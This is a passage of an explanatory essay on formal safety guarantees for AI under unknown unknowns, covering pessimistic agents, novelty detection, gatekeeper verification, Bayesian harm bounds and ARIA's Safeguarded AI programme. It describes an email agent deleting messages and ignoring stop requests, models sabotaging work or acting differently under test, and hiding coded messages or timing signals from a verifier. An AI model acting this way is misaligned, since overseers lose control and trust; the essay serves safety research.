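Lehman and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers neglect unknown unknowns because their formalisms leave them out. They call these unknowns "Knightian uncertainty", using the term more narrowly than Knight did. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that an agent will be used in the same world it was trained in.

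Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways. Robust Markov decision processes allow transition probabilities to vary, and meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to others. But the researcher still has to supply the ranges or the distribution of tasks. In the drone example, the planner can guard against a damage probability of up to 15% only because someone wrote down that interval.

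Other conventions hide risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps ahead counts about 0.004% as much as the same loss now. Developers also tend to evaluate one agent at a time during training, although a company may deploy hundreds of identical cars that all fail in the same rare weather. An agent that is very good at exploiting its training environment may come to depend on features the real world lacks.

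Lehman and colleagues don't expect neural networks to solve the problem by generalising from what they have learned. For example, an agent might find an unfamiliar mushroom whose size and shape lie between those of several edible kinds. If the agent interpolated, it would judge the mushroom safe to eat, but leaving it alone is wiser.

Their alternative is modelled on biological evolution. Evolution keeps producing organisms with different ways of surviving, and those that fail die out. Some survivors, such as the European zebra mussels that spread through North America's Great Lakes, cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Lehman and colleagues suggest that machine learning could likewise maintain many different solutions and test them against a changing world. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also argues that agents need an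 open-ended search for novelty as well as optimisation.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because it is based mainly on species that survived. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then died out. Evolution can continue after failures that a car manufacturer could not accept. Manufacturers could let designs fail in simulation instead, but the simulation would have to produce situations that nobody had thought of.

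The success of large AI models also challenges their argument, since these models rely on the formalisms it criticises. Lehman and colleagues reply that the models' training data are so broad that few everyday situations are truly new to them, and concede that the remaining failures are "a moving target". Dietterich considers these models a major advance because they can represent nearly everything people know, though what they have learned may be unreliable. Such models could therefore narrow the gap between what designers know and what the software represents, which mattered in Tempe, but they help less with things nobody knows yet.

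Researchers have also tried to change the formalisms. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) adds "growing awareness" to the Markov decision process, so that the agent can discover states missing from its model. The paper proves a limit on the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. This limit is competitive with those for methods whose models include every state from the start. The guarantee concerns efficient learning over many attempts, so it would not prevent a disaster the first time the agent meets a new state.

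*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The agent always takes the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, even if the first has been giving more. This is uncertainty in Knight's sense, but the probabilities are known unknowns because the agent receives their ranges in advance. The guarantee would no longer apply if the second probability fell outside its range, to 0.2 for example.

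### Pessimism over many world models

A designer might avoid listing threats by building an agent that prepares for every possible world at once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that comes close to this. It starts with a huge set of world models, each weighted by its probability, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the models with the greatest weight until they cover more than a share β of the total, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It can also ask a mentor, such as a trusted human, to choose for it.

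Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true world model. The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero, and c is the twin's initial weight divided by w.

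Until E happens, the true model and its twin make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The agent ignores only models whose combined weight is below 1 − β, so it has to consider the twin if the twin's weight is above this level. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent prefers another plan. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it asks the mentor. The rest of the proof shows that the true model's weight, and therefore the twin's, is unlikely ever to fall too far.

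The designer does not have to describe E, or even think of it, but does have to choose β, and the right value depends on c. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Suppose instead that each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, as in many theoretical priors, and that E takes 100 bits to describe. The required β is then within about 10⁻³⁴ of one. For any given β, the guarantee therefore still has a threat model, though a very broad one, which includes every event whose twin has enough weight. In practice, these are the events that are simple enough to describe.

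The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter regard this as harmless if the set includes every computable world, but nobody has a practical way to run such an agent. A smaller set would make the calculation feasible but might leave out the true world, which is the problem of Bayesian misspecification again. The set also has to contain the twins, so it must be rich enough to represent the events that the designer wants to avoid.

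Even under these assumptions, the agent avoids anything unprecedented, including new kinds of success as readily as new kinds of disaster, and the theorem doesn't protect against a disaster that has already happened once. The mentor has to take the first step toward any new kind of success or disaster, so the mentor's judgment matters a great deal. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

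### Detecting novelty

A less ambitious approach is to have the system detect when its model no longer applies. Dietterich came to this problem through a project to monitor the health of streams by identifying the insects in them. The researchers trained a classifier on 54 groups of insects, which it identified with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. The classifier had to assign each of these to one of its 54 groups.

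In 2011, the researchers estimated an equal error rate of 20% for detecting unfamiliar items. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector misses 20% of novel items and rejects 20% of familiar ones. In a sample of 900 familiar insects and 100 novel items, it would miss 20 novel items and reject 180 familiar insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

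Later methods use neural networks, and researchers usually measure them by AUROC, the probability that a random novel item receives a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. One of the better methods treats a low value of the network's highest class score, before conversion to probabilities, as a sign of novelty. In results Dietterich reported in 2024, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. If the scores of novel and familiar items followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, these figures would correspond to equal error rates of about 33% and 17%. The datasets differ from those in the insect study, but the problem was far from solved.

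Dietterich's explanation is that the network detects a lack of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained without elephants may flag an elephant as novel because the elephant's head activates few of the learned features, not because it has a trunk. A network trained on elephants would still classify one with wings as an elephant and would not detect the wings as new. The method can also raise a false alarm when something hides part of a familiar object.

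### A guarantee for novel categories

Even an imperfect detector can support a guarantee. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show how to choose a threshold that detects, say, 95% of novel items with high confidence, without any labelled examples of them. The designer needs a clean sample of familiar items and an unlabelled sample in which a share α of the items are novel. If the detector flags a share f of the clean sample and m of the mixed one, the share of novel items that it detects is

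f + (m − f)/α

Suppose the detector flags 5% of the clean sample and 13% of the mixed one. If 10% of the mixed sample is novel, the detector finds 5% + (13% − 5%)/0.1 = 85% of the novel items. The designer can lower the threshold until the calculated share reaches the target.

The designer rarely knows α, but an upper limit is enough. If the designer assumes 20% when the truth is 10%, the formula gives 45% instead of 85%, so the chosen threshold is more cautious than necessary. Assuming too low a value is dangerous because the designer would think the detector better than it is. If the designer assumes 9%, for example, the formula gives 94%.

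Rare novelties also require very large samples. For 95% confidence that the detection rate is within five percentage points of its target, the theorem requires about 315,000 items in each sample when α is 10%, and about 35 million when it is 1%. The theorem does not limit false alarms, so a weak detector may have to flag most familiar items as well. The guarantee also assumes that future novel items resemble those in the mixed sample, but an insect species that first reaches the stream next year might look quite different.

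A detector also needs a safe response. As Lehman and colleagues note, recognising that a situation is new does not determine what an agent should do. An insect classifier can set a specimen aside for an expert, but a car travelling at 20 m/s has to act immediately. The software in Tempe classified the woman as an unknown object several times, but responded by assuming that she would not move.

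## Whether such guarantees can cover general-purpose AI

The software in Tempe only had to drive, and its designers still left out something important. A general-purpose AI system may write code, give medical advice and operate other software on the same day, and much more can go wrong. Some researchers nevertheless want such systems to act only under a formal guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main proposal.

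### The proposal as an argument

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that they do. The AI can remain a black box, because a "gatekeeper" blocks any output that has not passed verification.

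Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

The argument for a guarantee needs four premises:

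1. Engineers can model the relevant threats.
2. They can specify harm precisely enough for a proof.
3. They, or their software, can compute the proof.
4. The deployed system matches the one in the proof.
5. Therefore, the probability that the system causes the specified harm is below the proved bound.

Critics sometimes argue against a stronger claim than this, that the system will never fail. Martinez Suñe replied to one such critic that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can include probabilities.

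The bound also has to allow for errors in the model. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The value of ε cannot be derived from the proof, and neither could the share of trips on which a car's threat model fails.

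### Can anyone model the threats?

The best argument for this premise is that a vague model can still be correct. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under each one.

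Ammann applies the idea to viruses. Predicting how ill a new virus would make someone would require an impossibly detailed simulation of the body. Showing that it cannot infect people might only require comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and checking that no pair lets the virus in. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

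Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers this kind of biology wildly out of reach. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that acquiring the missing knowledge would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A virus that destroyed wheat would pass even a perfect version of Ammann's test. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, prefers to keep biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, but the board has to judge every new sequence.

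Dietterich, in a comment quoted by Ammann, says that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect account of one's own ignorance. Dalrymple and colleagues answer such objections partly by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to hold.

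Their other reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This seems weaker, because an AI can choose a plan that relies only on the parts of the world it predicts well, whereas the guarantee has to cover every plan.

Ammann limits the claim to fields with solid science where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Natural language is too open, so chatbots are a poor fit. Generality would come from building many narrow applications with the same tools. In the discussion below Ammann's post, a critic who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper complained that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are needed, but discuss only closed domains when arguing that they are feasible. The complaint seems fair. A general-purpose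 model could work behind a gatekeeper on a power grid, but the guarantee would cover the grid and not the model's other uses.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guaranteeing a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and where. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

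Ammann answers that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can define a set of states to avoid, or sometimes an even simpler condition. In a "black-box simplex" design, an advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler, trusted controller as a backup. The verifier checks only that the trusted controller could still recover after the next step or two. In the car, the verifier would check before each move that the brakes could still stop it in time.

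This works well where a safe fallback exists, such as stopping a car. But no backup controller can recall a confidential email once someone has read it, so the specification has to identify harms of that kind in advance.

A very capable AI might also hide something harmful, such as a coded message, inside a solution that meets the specification. To prevent this, Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few useful tasks have a single correct answer. Any working program, for example, can be rewritten in many ways. Ammann therefore suggests a looser alternative that limits how much information the AI's choice among solutions can carry. A commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information.

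### Can anyone compute the proof?

Progress in AI has strengthened this premise more than the others. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Ammann noted in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of major research theorems.

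Hatfield-Dodds objects that the weights of large models are impossible to reason about formally. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proofs concern the AI's outputs and their effects in the world model, not its weights.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a more basic, logical limit, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The proof adapts an idea from Alan Turing, using a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop and then does the opposite of what the AI predicts. Any prediction would be false, so a safe AI must stay silent, and the program waits forever. A person who trusts the AI can work out that the program never stops,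 but the AI cannot give that answer, so it is not an AGI.

This rules out an AI that is both perfectly truthful and able to answer everything people can. This limit is less of a problem for a gatekeeper, which can refuse whatever it fails to verify. The practical question is how often the gatekeeper would refuse useful actions.

Some verifiers also offer less than a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from no guarantee to a short proof that people can read. Methods in the middle of the scale produce estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing time. Ammann acknowledges that such an estimate cannot be trusted at any given moment, because the search may have missed an important possibility.

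### Does the proof describe the machine in use?

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain design errors. They did not prove that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the computer in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

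Ammann proposes tying each proof to its system with cryptographic signatures and running the system on hardware that reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that extend to the physical components, because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through their hardware. Even without an attacker, rounding errors can make a neural network behave differently from the model that was verified. Still, engineers can inspect and test a machine, so the premise that the running system matches the verified model looks more manageable than the premises about threats and harm.

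### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system meant to avoid relying on a single world model. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the system weights many theories of the world by Bayes' rule and relies on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible, which here is the one that gives the highest probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

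To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let w be the true theory's prior weight. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every moment,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories

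The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which does not rise on average when the data come from the true theory. Like the bettor's capital in the test of exchangeability, this reciprocal therefore has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw. Since all the weights add up to one, the true theory then always passes the test for being kept, and the maximum includes its estimate.

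Suppose w is one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, so α has to be below one in 100,000. After some observations, three theories remain:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.99% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.01% | 40% |

The weighted average risk is 0.023%. But theory C's weight of one in 10,000 is still ten times the limit for α, so the system keeps C and the bound is 40%. A gatekeeper would block the action because of C.

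Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 90% guarantee required an α below about one in 10,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With moderate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. With high values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

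A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent's data isn't independent if its actions change what it sees next.

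### When no theory is true

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight. If it is missing, w is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. If every theory on the list leaves out the same chemical reaction, for example, they may all imply that an explosive mixture is harmless, and the highest of their harm estimates will then also be low.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth, as in the earlier results on misspecification. This helps with ordinary predictions, but the theory that best predicts everyday observations could still be badly wrong about a disaster that has not happened yet.

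Even a complete list of theories may leave the definition of harm uncertain. One theory might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what the sensors record. Both make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors, so no earlier data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the system keeps both theories, so it can avoid a first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

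The theorem also assumes exact weights, which nobody can calculate for a rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating them with neural networks, but ask how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption about the true theory. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, much like a credal set, rather than a single distribution. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is zero, with no constraint on the others. A Bayesian agent would need a theory of all the digits, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use this pattern without one. It chooses the policy with the best worst case across the distributions in the set.

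The truth then has to lie inside one of the sets, which is an easier condition to meet than one theory being exactly right. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved for some classes of repeated choices that the agent's average reward approaches the amount it could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start. Appel and Kosoy extended such results to a wider range of problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). These theorems limit the total reward lost while learning, so they don't rule out a single irreversible mistake. They also guarantee nothing if the truth lies outside every set.

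### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

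ARIA cancelled a strand of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write formal models and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that rapid progress in AI had led him to expect ordinary commercial systems to acquire most of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for formal modelling and proof.

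ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but events disproved this. Ammann adds in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Some of the work on physical systems produced results. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The theory strand has supported research on representing uncertainty, including a project of Kosoy's that ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as closed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

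Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are already formal. An earlier American programme built systems around seL4, a small verified operating-system core, and these systems, including one on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Proofs like seL4's used to take experts years, and companies now want AI to produce them. In *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, Dina (2026) reports on a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

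The specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is valid. Ammann's thesis therefore treats the specifications and assumptions as the parts people most need to audit.

AI can also help with modelling, by drafting models and looking for counterexamples. But while a small program can check whether a proof is correct, even if its author is unreliable, no program can certify that a model includes everything that matters in the world.

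### What developers, laws and standards provide

AI developers' safety reports mostly describe tests, safeguards and attempts to break the model. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives one of the more explicit arguments from this kind of evidence. It assesses the risk that one of the company's models might deliberately undermine people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and rates that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". This is a reasoned judgment rather than a proved bound, and it is based on the model's observed behaviour, its limited abilities and the monitoring around it.

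It is hard to derive a statistical guarantee from such tests, because trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only if future use resembles the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case even a very large number of successful trials would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a formal guarantee. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include having backup systems. Where appropriate, they need measures against threats such as manipulated training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum failure probability. Separate rules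 for the most capable general-purpose models require developers to carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of documents on the robustness of neural networks, comes closer to the guarantees in earlier sections. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to show, for example, that a network's output stays stable throughout a range of inputs, which the user has to choose. This approach suits an image classifier much better than an agent with access to someone's email, because nobody knows how to write down the range of situations that matter for such an agent.

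### An emptied inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described an accident with an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. This had worked on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent started deleting emails and ignored messages Yue sent from a phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

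Yue had foreseen the harm, which is why the instruction existed. The cause was harder to foresee, although developers knew that condensing a conversation can lose details. A gatekeeper outside the agent could have blocked every deletion that Yue had not approved, even if nobody had thought of that cause. This is an advantage of checking an AI's actions over trying to predict everything that might go wrong inside it.

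The rule is easy to enforce because deleting an email is a specific command that a program can recognise. Detecting a polite but misleading reply to a colleague would require information about the facts and about how the colleague would interpret the reply. The gatekeeper could require approval for every outgoing message, but Yue would then have to read each one and notice whether it was misleading.
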